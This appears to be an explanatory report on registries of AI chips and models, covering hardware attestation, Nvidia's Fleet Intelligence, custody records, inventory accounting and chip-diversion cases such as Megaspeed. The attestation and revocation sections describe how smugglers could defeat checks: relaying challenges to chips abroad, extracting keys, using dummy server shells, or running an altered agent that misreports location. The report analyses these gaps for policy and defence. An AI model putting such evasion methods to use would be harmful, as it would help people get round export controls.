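# Registries of AI Compute and Model Provenance: Design, Governance and Roots of Trust

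## What a registry of AI chips and models is

A registry of AI compute is a maintained record of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems, and of who is responsible for each chip. A registry of models covers the trained systems and may also record their provenance: the developer, parent models, data, code and training hardware. Parts of such registries already exist. Chip makers number their products and issue digital certificates for them, export authorities grant licences, some governments collect filings from model developers, and software publishers log their signatures. These parts developed separately, and it is an open question in late 2026 whether to strengthen them or to build a new system that a regulator, a chip seller and a foreign government would all accept.

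Malaysia illustrates the gap. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, could not say who rents the chips there because his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, since nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before and confidentiality agreements bind most of them. Colocation operators, which supply the physical infrastructure for other firms' machines, may not know who ends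 up using the computing power. The ministry does not know who imports the chips either, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Even a full customer list would not show officials which models those customers had trained.

### Where the idea comes from

Proposals to register chips and large models took shape in 2023. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a "chip owner directory" as part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips, which requires a complete list to draw from. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, described the same idea as a list of numbered chips and their owners, updated whenever a chip changed hands, broke or went out of service. For models, Hadfield, Cuéllar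 and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers file confidential descriptions with their governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed in February 2024. Three Cambridge University institutes led the study alongside OpenAI and the research group GovAI, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024). The University of Cambridge presented an international chip registry, with regular audits and a report of every transfer, as a source of precise information on how much computing power each nation and company holds. The study itself is more tentative. It lists the registry as one of four ways to give regulators visibility, describes its ideas as exploratory, and discusses how corrupt or oppressive policymakers might misuse the data.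 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes unique chip numbers and a registry in the first phase of a proposed treaty, whose members would promise not to use their best chips for excessively risky training runs.

### Five jobs

A registry identifies objects and names who is responsible for them, under rules for adding, changing and disputing entries. The registrant is the company or person in whose name an entry is made. A relying party is anyone who acts on an entry, such as a regulator, customer or foreign government. Running a registry involves five separate jobs, and a record can do some of them well and others not at all.

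A chip registry needs a reliable way to identify each chip. According to Asterisk, advanced chips already leave the factory with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, however, treats adding a physical identifier cheaply and without harming the chip as an unsolved problem. The disagreement matters because a registry can't reliably identify a chip by a number that a smuggler can file off or copy. One candidate for a physical identifier is a physically unclonable function, which derives a fingerprint from the tiny irregularities of an individual device.

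The registry must next link the object to a registrant and keep that link current. In Shavit's scheme, custody passes from the fabrication plant to the packaging firm to the buyer. If wafers or unpackaged chips disappear on the way, the most recent holder is responsible. The registry then ties the chip's number to its owner, and somebody must update the entry after a resale or an accident. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes recording serial numbers, ownership history, declared end use, and every transfer between organisations or across borders. A dated history of this kind is a custody record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one that runs from fabrication to destruction, modelled on the accounts that states keep of nuclear material.

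A registry entry starts as an unverified claim, so the registry or an outside auditor must check it by visiting a site or comparing the buyer's and seller's reports of a sale. Publishing entries is a separate task, and access to them can be limited. Hadfield and colleagues would keep disclosures within government to protect trade secrets, and they contrast this with the public database in the EU's then-draft AI Act. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns, however, that a regulator who pools such information creates an unusually attractive target for spies.

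Disputes get the least attention in the early proposals. Hadfield and colleagues would remove a developer from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. They would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so removal would take a product off the market, yet they describe no appeal. Shavit foresees an investigation when an owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed, but this covers only one kind of factual dispute. It is still an open question who would decide between two companies that claim the same chip, or who would correct an entry that a registrant says is wrong.

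A Chinese registry that already lists AI servers does several of these jobs but gives an export official little useful information. Reuters reporters examined dozens of filings in a central-bank credit registry that tracks equipment used to secure loans and other financing, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that one transaction covered 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 chips in all, at up to $450,000 a server. The filings describe the equipment, link it to the companies that raised money on it, and in many cases give its location. They do not show whether the servers held chips that US rules bar from China, or how and when the equipment entered the country. Lenders don't need an import history to know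 what they can seize if a borrower stops paying.

### Chips, data centres, models and claims

Chips are the easiest of the four to register. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons: large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a physical good, anyone can measure a chip's performance, and very few companies can make one. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 able to produce chips at the necessary precision, so a rogue plant making untracked "ghost chips" near the state of the art is unlikely. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a known plant might still under-report its output, and suggests installing instruments on the production line or checking the plant's purchases of materials. Chips already sold are a harder problem. By 2023 makers had sold hundreds of thousands, many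 without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

A data centre stays in one place, and a large one draws a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a data centre registry as separate from a chip registry, partly so that it can cover buildings that hold no AI chips yet but could later. It suggests a threshold of one megawatt, the power draw of roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and rates both registries as feasible within a year. Malaysia is considering a law that would require companies planning to build data centres there to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processors they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). It is harder to record what happens inside a data centre, because most AI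 developers rent their chips and reach them over a network. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the user may be three different companies, and the user can change from week to week.

A model, unlike a chip, is a set of files of numbers, called weights, and a copy of those files is as good as the original. Shavit concedes that people can copy a trained model's weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards, so no registry can count copies of a model the way it counts chips. It is also not obvious when two models are the same one. Developers can compress a large model, distil it into a smaller one, or change its behaviour with a little extra training, and somebody must then decide whether the result needs a new entry. Hadfield and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by requiring developers to register any model above a threshold of size and capability,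 which they would have set slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A chip registry cannot replace a model registry, because some powerful models need few chips. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than any human expert and took about a hundredth of the computation of GPT-4 to train.

Provenance claims, such as that a firm trained a model from scratch on its own chips, are the hardest to verify. An inspector who has only the finished weights cannot reliably tell how they were produced. Shavit describes a partial remedy in which the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the weights, and a verifier reruns a few segments to check that they produce roughly the same weights. Researchers have since found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original version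 of this test.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

Most proposals for checking entries remotely rely on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the digest, or hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. A common function, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The digest of a large model's weights is also 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A developer can therefore give an inspector the digest of a training transcript today and the transcript itself next year, and the inspector can tell whether anyone altered it in between.

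A digital signature links a message to the person or device that signed it. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Software combines the private key with the digest of a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device, person or organisation.

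Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a chip in a distant data centre is the genuine chip number 1001 and runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. In simplified form:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a private key of its own. With the key of the production line, the maker signs a certificate that the matching public key belongs to chip 1001.
2. With its root key, the maker signs a second certificate, for the production-line key. The two certificates form a certificate chain.
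3. The regulator obtains the maker's root public key in advance and installs it in its own software. This key is the trust anchor.
4. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and a digest of its firmware, with a signature from its own key. Such a report is an attestation, and the random number prevents anyone from sending back an old one.
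5. The regulator's software checks the report against the chip's public key, then each certificate in turn up to the trust anchor, and compares the firmware digest with the approved one.

If every step succeeds, the regulator knows that something holding chip 1001's private key signed this report after the request went out. It does not learn who rents the chip or what they train on it. The regulator can attribute the signature to the chip itself only if the key has stayed inside it. Shavit lists key extraction among the weaknesses chip designers must guard against, because a thief with the key could fake the chip's records. Model developers can use the same tools by signing the digest of their weights and entering the signature in a transparency log, an append-only public record that exposes later tampering.

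### Keys and institutions

The regulator in the example stops checking at the trust anchor because it has nothing to check the anchor against. A relying party's root of trust is whatever it accepts without further proof. The root in the example is technical, a key. A root can also be institutional, as when a bank takes the companies office's word that a firm exists.

Every technical root of trust has an institution behind it, because somebody generated the key, guards it and decides what to sign with it. Nvidia now requires specialist cloud firms outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool it uses to verify the identity and location of hardware, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A government that relies on the results has to trust Nvidia, however good the cryptography is. Shavit proposes a separate remedy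 for each kind of root. Open-source designs for the security hardware would let a suspicious government look for back doors itself, and an international consortium would monitor the supply chain on behalf of states that do not trust one another. Publishing the designs would still leave open who should sit on the consortium. According to Asterisk, a government agency would most likely run the registry itself, but an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do so. The Chinese and American governments are unlikely to see these options as interchangeable.

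With either kind of root, a valid signature shows whose key signed a statement, but the statement can still be false. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a server system with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, assembled by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company said that it required customers to give written assurances against diversion, and that it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. A digital signature on such an assurance would have shown which customer gave it, which is useful in a lawsuit, but not where the server went next. To learn that, Gigabyte would have needed a custody record that continued after the first sale, and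 someone to check the server's location in person.

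## How a chip proves its identity

Gigabyte could trace the servers reportedly found in Shanghai because their serial numbers matched its shipping records. This method works only if somebody reads the right number and nobody has altered it. Hardware attestation lets a chip identify itself without a label, by signing a fresh message with its own key. Nvidia has built this into its recent data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and runs a service that checks the signed replies. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses that service. The software was at first optional for data-centre operators, but in November 2026 Nvidia started requiring it for some foreign customers.

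### From the factory to a checked reply

Nvidia offers GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and models from the company that operates the server. The customer withholds a secret, such as the key that decrypts its model, until the machine has shown that it is genuine and unmodified. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* outlines the check. It extends the earlier example of chip 1001 with a central checking service and a test for revoked certificates:

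1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the silicon. Neither the server's software nor the chip's own firmware can read it.
2. Nvidia certifies the matching public key, through a chain that ends at its root key.
3. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip takes measurements, which are digests of the firmware and settings it is running. It signs them together with the random number.
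5. Software on the server sends this signed evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service checks the signature, the random number and each certificate up to the root.
6. The service compares the measurements with a reference integrity manifest, a list of correct values that Nvidia produces whenever it builds a new version of the chip's firmware.
7. The service checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates, and returns a pass or a fail.

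The random number must come from the party that will rely on the reply, or from a service that party trusts. An operator who could choose the number could collect a signed reply while the chip was still in an approved building, then present it after shipping the chip elsewhere.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a passed one. The chip may be counterfeit if its certificates do not lead back to Nvidia's root, but if only the measurements don't match the expected values, the operator may just be running old firmware. A registry should record which check failed, because an inspector would treat the two cases differently.

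Other companies can do part of the verification. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can check the evidence on a local machine instead of calling Nvidia's service every time. According to Intel, the local verifier still gets the reference manifests and certificate statuses from Nvidia. A foreign regulator that ran its own verifier this way would therefore depend on Nvidia to tell it which firmware and keys to trust.

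### What a valid reply leaves open

A valid reply shows that a genuine chip with recognised firmware has just answered, provided its key has never leaked. The chip does not have to be in the server the verifier contacted. A server in an approved building could forward the random number to a chip in another country and send back the reply, and the signature would still be valid. Timing the reply is one way to limit how far away the chip can be.

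The reply does not identify the owner either. Nvidia certifies the key at the factory, before any sale, so the certificate identifies only the device, and someone has to use sales records to link it to a buyer. A reply can help when two companies claim the same chip, since only someone with access to the server can produce one. But this shows who controls the chip rather than who owns it, and a firm that leases out its chips may own thousands that it does not control.

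The reply also doesn't show who is renting the chip or what it is running. Nvidia has reportedly required cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). An operator could break that rule even if every chip in its data centre passed attestation, because its customer list is a separate record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that would also report how much computation a job used, or which chips worked on it together. The paper identifies open questions about how to build such functions securely without exposing the chip owner's trade secrets.

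The largest gap is that a chip may never reply. In confidential computing, an operator wants its chips to reply because a customer who gets no valid reply will withhold its secrets and use another provider. The holder of a smuggled chip has no such incentive, since the chip computes just as well without replying. A chip may also fail to reply because it is broken, switched off, in storage, behind a firewall or in another country. A registry can learn something from a missing reply only if it has a list of the chips that should reply and staff to follow up on those that don't.

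### Serial numbers and AMD's processors

A printed serial number has some advantages over attestation. An inspector can read it on a chip of any generation, with the power off and without installing anything on the operator's servers. It also helps after a diversion, as in the Gigabyte case, because the number leads back to a shipment even if the current holder refuses to cooperate. Its weakness is that a copied label looks like the original.

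A US criminal case shows where a cryptographic check would help. In 2026 prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert around $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware reported that the alleged scheme relied on falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, while the genuine hardware travelled onward after inspections. A dummy shell can carry a convincing label, but it has no private key with which to sign a random number. If an inspector challenged every chip on site with the servers cut off from the outside network, it would also be much harder to relay the challenge to a chip abroad. But a single visit cannot show that the hardware stayed there afterwards. Label checks and key checks work best together. If the maker records the printed number and the device certificate in the same entry, an inspector can notice when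 a label and a key do not match.

AMD's best-known attestation scheme, SEV-SNP, runs on its server processors and isolates virtual machines from the company that runs the server. Each processor derives a signing key from secrets inside the chip, and AMD certifies the public half through a chain that ends at AMD's own root key. The signed report covers the software a virtual machine started with, so a verifier can learn more about the workload from it than from a report on GPU firmware. Nvidia's confidential computing combines the GPU's report with measurements from an AMD or Intel processor before the customer releases any secrets.

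For a chip registry, however, SEV-SNP identifies the wrong component, the central processor. A smuggler could remove the AI chips from a server and leave the processor in place, still responding to attestation requests. A registry that covered AMD's AI accelerators would need a key in each accelerator. It would also need to accept AMD's root key alongside Nvidia's, since neither company's certificates lead back to the other's root.

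### Which chips can reply

A software update cannot give a private key to a chip that left the factory without one, so a chip's age limits how a registry can verify it. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of the company's data-centre chips but attests only the newer two.

| Generation | Example | Monitored by Fleet Intelligence | Attested by Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
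| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence leaves out Hopper, although the chip has an attestation function and Intel offers to verify H100 chips for confidential computing. This may be because Fleet Intelligence attests only machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, as Nvidia's *DEB Installation* specifies. Nvidia might be able to add support for Hopper in software. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such mechanisms do not always need new hardware, since firmware or driver updates can build on security features already in the chip. This would not work for a chip that lacks those features.

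The older chips matter because smugglers have been moving them. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips passing through routes in the region. They were A100s, H100s and chips of the AD102 series, which Nvidia sells mainly for graphics. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest any of them. Coverage should improve as operators replace old hardware, but the chips they retire will still work, and some will go to new owners.

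### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence has two parts: an agent, which is a program on each server, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, memory errors and utilisation and sends the readings to the cloud service, which shows the operator its whole fleet on a dashboard. On Blackwell and later chips, the agent also collects signed evidence. The attestation service checks this evidence daily or on demand, and the result appears in the operator's inventory. The most useful part for an auditor is a report, which the operator can download, listing the operator's chips and their current status.

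Nvidia has published the agent's source code. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent as a read-only program that uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1% of processor time, and that can write its readings to a local file instead of sending them anywhere. Operators can read the code to see what the agent reports to Nvidia. The code gives a regulator less assurance, because the operator installs the agent with full administrative rights, could run an altered copy, and can remove the agent with one command. An altered copy could not forge the chip's signature, but it could misreport anything the chip does not sign.

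This matters most for location. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which represent physical or cloud sites, and Nvidia instructs operators to pass the zone's name to the agent when they enrol a server. An inventory entry for a Blackwell chip therefore combines an identity backed by cryptography with a location label that the operator typed. Nvidia has separately developed software that estimates a chip's position from network delays, Tom's Hardware reported. But the company has not said how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Until it does, an auditor should treat the zone as much weaker evidence than the chip's identity.

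Fleet Intelligence cannot turn a chip off. When Nvidia first described the service, which it was promoting as useful to operators, it said the software was read-only and could not change a chip's configuration. It added that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. In August 2025, the company had already argued against requiring switches that could remotely disable exported chips without the user's consent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware noted that if Nvidia found through the service that some of its chips had reached China, it could not disable them, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

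O'Gara and colleagues describe the alternative, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence and a regulator can withhold renewal. A smuggler who kept a chip from reporting could then lose the use of it. But licensing would also give the licence issuer power over every honest customer's data centre, and foreign buyers would have good reason to object. Fleet Intelligence is easier for them to accept because it can at most prompt an investigation.

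### From option to requirement

Nvidia introduced the service in December 2025 as an opt-in product for keeping GPU fleets cool, busy and correctly configured. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, which gave Nvidia feedback before the release.

The first reported requirement to use Fleet Intelligence came in November 2026. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in the service to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, people familiar with the requirement told Bloomberg, according to Tom's Hardware. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, which Nvidia can withhold from companies that don't enrol. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. At that point, the service remained voluntary outside the partner programme, and Nvidia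 did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia says this will let these customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over advanced chips that had reached China. Bloomberg considers the overhaul a departure from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

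It is unclear how strictly the rule will apply. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar found no stated procedure for enforcing the requirement or penalty for ignoring it. Nvidia's main leverage is probably future supply, and at least one reseller has responded to it. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, a US firm with a regional hub in Malaysia, said the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that new export rules were adding a layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed screening. Nvidia's leverage is weaker over a company that already has its chips, or that buys them through intermediaries and never deals with Nvidia.

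Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It did not say what share of its chips in service this is, or how many of the 100,000 are recent enough to sign a reply. Some comparisons give a sense of scale:

- Nvidia itself operates "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in its DGX Cloud.
- The largest data centres under construction in 2025 would each hold hundreds of thousands of advanced GPUs, according to O'Gara and colleagues.
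- Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for suspected diversion, lost 68.4 megawatts of capacity at one Malaysian data centre when the landlord ended its contract in April 2026. At the rough rate of 1,000 H100s per megawatt, that site alone could have housed some 68,000 chips.

Coverage is therefore about the size of one very large cluster, probably a few per cent of Nvidia's installed base at most. This is a rough inference, because the comparisons do not give a proper estimate of the total. The enrolled chips are also unrepresentative. Until November 2026 they belonged mainly to operators who had chosen to install the software, and a company hiding chips would not have volunteered them.

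The new requirement should cover chips that matter more for export control, but it will not by itself reveal chips that an operator doesn't enrol. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a dashboard of the hosts whose GPUs the operator has enrolled. Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 chips, enrols 8,000 and sends the rest to China. Its dashboard would show 8,000 chips in good order. To detect the other 2,000, an auditor would have to compare the inventory with Nvidia sales records that trace each chip through any resellers to the company. Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Such a count is better evidence than an enrolment figure if it starts from the number sold and if the counters could tell a working chip from an empty shell.

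### Revocation and recovery

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some attestation hardware. Someone who extracts a chip's private key can sign replies on an ordinary computer and keep the chip listed in Kuala Lumpur after it has been moved. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering, possibly by attackers with the resources of a state, as a problem that still needs research, so a registry has to assume that some keys will leak.

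The standard remedy is revocation, in which the maker marks a certificate as no longer valid and verifiers find out when they check its status online. This helps only if somebody notices the leak. A single verifier may never notice, since a stolen key produces valid signatures. A registry that keeps every reply is more likely to notice, because it could detect the same identity answering from two networks at once or reporting two different firmware versions within the same hour. Revocation also fails if verifiers skip the status check or rely too long on an old saved result.

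The damage a revocation does depends on which key has leaked. If one device's key leaks, Nvidia can revoke that device's certificate without affecting the rest of the fleet. If the leaked key is one Nvidia uses to certify a whole batch of chips, revoking it removes the proof of identity from every chip in the batch, even though almost all of them have honest owners. A leak of the root key would be worse still, because every relying party would have to install a new trust anchor and nobody could be sure which older certificates were genuine.

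Flawed firmware is easier to recover from than a stolen key. The maker releases a corrected version with a new reference manifest and withdraws approval from the old version, so chips that have not updated fail the check. AMD's processors also derive the signing key partly from the firmware version, so an update gives the processor a new key, which AMD certifies separately. An attacker who stole only the previous key cannot impersonate the updated chip.

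None of this repairs a chip whose permanent secret has leaked, because nobody can replace a key that the factory fused into the silicon. The chip will run as well as before, but it can never again prove remotely which chip it is. Its owner may have done nothing wrong, for example if they bought it second-hand from whoever extracted the key. The registry would need a way to keep the chip's entry active without a signature, such as sending an inspector to check the printed serial number against the entry, and a rule for how often to repeat the inspection.

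## How holdings of AI chips are recorded

An inspector who has identified chip 1001 in a server in Johor, by its signed reply or serial number, still needs the chip's custody record to tell whether it belongs there. Parts of this record already exist in sales ledgers, customs declarations and repair logs, but different organisations keep them and seldom compare them.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

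Someone has to report each event in a chip's life, and the report is more reliable if a second party can check it against their own records. The arrangement below combines published proposals with paperwork that companies and customs offices already produce.

| Event | Who reports it | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's designer, such as Nvidia | The plant that makes the chip and the firm that packages it |
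| Sale | The seller | The buyer, on receipt |
| Export and import | The exporter and the importer | Customs authorities at both ends |
| Installation | The chip's owner | The data centre's landlord, or the chip's own signed reply |
| Lease | The owner | The company that takes the lease |
| Resale | The old owner | The new owner, or a lender with a claim on the chip |
| Repair | The owner | The repair firm or the maker |
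| Destruction | The owner | A recycler, or an inspector who watches |

Manufacture is the easiest event to record. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US chip registry in 2024, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95%, so the government would need only two or three companies to comply. The best time to open an entry is after final testing, because a silicon wafer yields an unpredictable number of working chips. Plants and packagers can then compare the designer's count with their own. They already have to ask whose designs they are handling, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave them procedures for doing so. According to Holland & Knight, since November 2026 they have also needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer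 is neither approved nor authorised.

A chip may change hands several times before anyone switches it on, passing from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor and a cloud company. At each sale, the seller should list each chip's serial number, and the registry should update its record only when the buyer confirms the list. If a buyer confirms 992 chips out of 1,000, the registry's staff learn at once which eight are missing. The method fails when one person controls both the buyer and the seller, because that person can make their reports match.

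A smuggler has to deceive the customs authorities on both sides of a border only if they compare records. For some exports, the United States has added an independent check. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for selling certain chips to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a qualified laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, must test the chips, though it may pick a representative sample from each batch. The laboratory can confirm what the chips are when they leave, but not where they go after delivery. The rule also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. Enforcing that limit requires reliable running totals of both quantities.

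When chips are installed or leased, the registry must record the owner and the holder separately, because a company's chips are often in another company's building. A landlord can confirm that a tenant's servers arrived, but may not be able to confirm which chips are inside. Unlike a lease of the machines, short-term cloud rental does not change the custody record, because the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner.

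Resale between two foreign companies is the hardest event for a registry to cover. The US government already requires American organisations to report transfers of some items, such as defence equipment, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of a sale between two parties abroad. The US could try to do so by expanding its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, and cutting off companies that did not comply, though Convergence Analysis expected substantial resistance from allies. A gentler approach would be for chip makers to honour warranties only for the registered owner, which would give second-hand buyers a reason to insist that the transfer be registered.

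Repairs can make a record wrong even when everyone is honest. When a maker replaces a faulty chip under warranty, the owner's total stays the same but the serial number changes, so the registry has to close one entry and open another. Unless the maker confirms the repair, an owner could also explain a missing chip indefinitely by saying it was away for repair. Destruction is even easier to fake, because a crushed chip cannot sign a message and may have no legible label. A recycler's certificate is weak evidence because the owner pays the recycler. It is probably enough for a few dozen chips, but a batch of several thousand would justify sending an inspector to watch the destruction.

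### Balancing the account

With these events on file, a registry can calculate how many chips a company should have and compare the figure with a physical count. Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation for uranium and plutonium:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements − counted stock = discrepancy

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, sells 3,000 and scraps 500. It should end the year with 48,500. If inspectors count 48,260, then 240 chips are unaccounted for, about half a per cent of the expected stock.

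The explanation may be ordinary. Some of the 240 chips may be in a repair shop or an unopened crate, or a clerk may have entered one delivery twice. Because every chip has its own number, registry staff can list the missing ones and ask about each, which they couldn't do with a few missing grams of powder.

The calculation depends on where each figure comes from. The figure for receipts must come from the sellers, because a company that diverted 2,000 chips on delivery could leave them out of both its own books and Fleet Intelligence, and the discrepancy would still be 240. A discrepancy of zero can also mislead if inspectors count boxes without checking identities, since an owner could fill the gaps with broken chips or with chips borrowed from another owner for the inspection.

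The nuclear comparison is most useful for procedure. In nuclear accounting, the sender and receiver both report each shipment, inspectors count the stock periodically, and a discrepancy prompts an inquiry but is not treated as an accusation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also takes its security standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It argues that chip-monitoring equipment should reveal tampering, because making it impossible for a determined state to tamper is unrealistic.

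In one respect, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Plants handle uranium and plutonium as powders and liquids, which they can measure only within a margin of error, and some of the material sticks to the pipes. Chips can be counted exactly, so a gap between the records and the count always has a cause that someone could in principle find.

Other differences make the comparison less useful. Detectors at ports can pick up radiation from plutonium, while a crate of AI chips looks much like a crate of other electronics. The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of material a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, but nobody has established how many missing chips are dangerous. Chips also lose their value within years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia, so a discrepancy in chip records from 2024 will matter less in 2030. Finally, a thief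 has to take plutonium away to use it, but a foreign company could use all 48,260 chips in the example over a network without causing a discrepancy in the account.

### The Megaspeed case

Authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States are reported to be investigating whether Megaspeed helped to move restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and brings in its own servers. Several organisations had records of this equipment:

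- Trade records showed more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025, of Nvidia technology that US rules bar from China, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026).
- Exporters' declarations in Singapore gave Malaysia as the destination of servers that Singaporean authorities suspect went elsewhere, as The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports.
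- Malaysia had no import permits to consult, because it does not require any for AI chips. It has required a permit to re-export high-performance US chips since July 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026).
- Inspectors had seen some of the chips. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that US export officials, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had made several visits in six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers.

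Malaysia introduced its re-export permit just after the year in which the 200 shipments arrived, so permit files would not record any re-export of those chips during that year. The site visits don't make up for the missing records, since the ministry describes its own visits as routine monitoring and says that it never cleared either company.

Investigators had only partial figures for the receipts and the count in the balance equation, and no independent figure for shipments out of Malaysia. No office had all the terms, so none could do the subtraction. In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its graphics processors, which would supply the count but not the receipts.

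By mid-November, the Malaysian ministry had announced no finding of wrongdoing and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. The Straits Times reports that the US government has since blacklisted several companies affiliated with Megaspeed. The blacklisting is an administrative decision and does not establish that the chips went to China. DayOne Data Centers cut its ties with Speedmatrix after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

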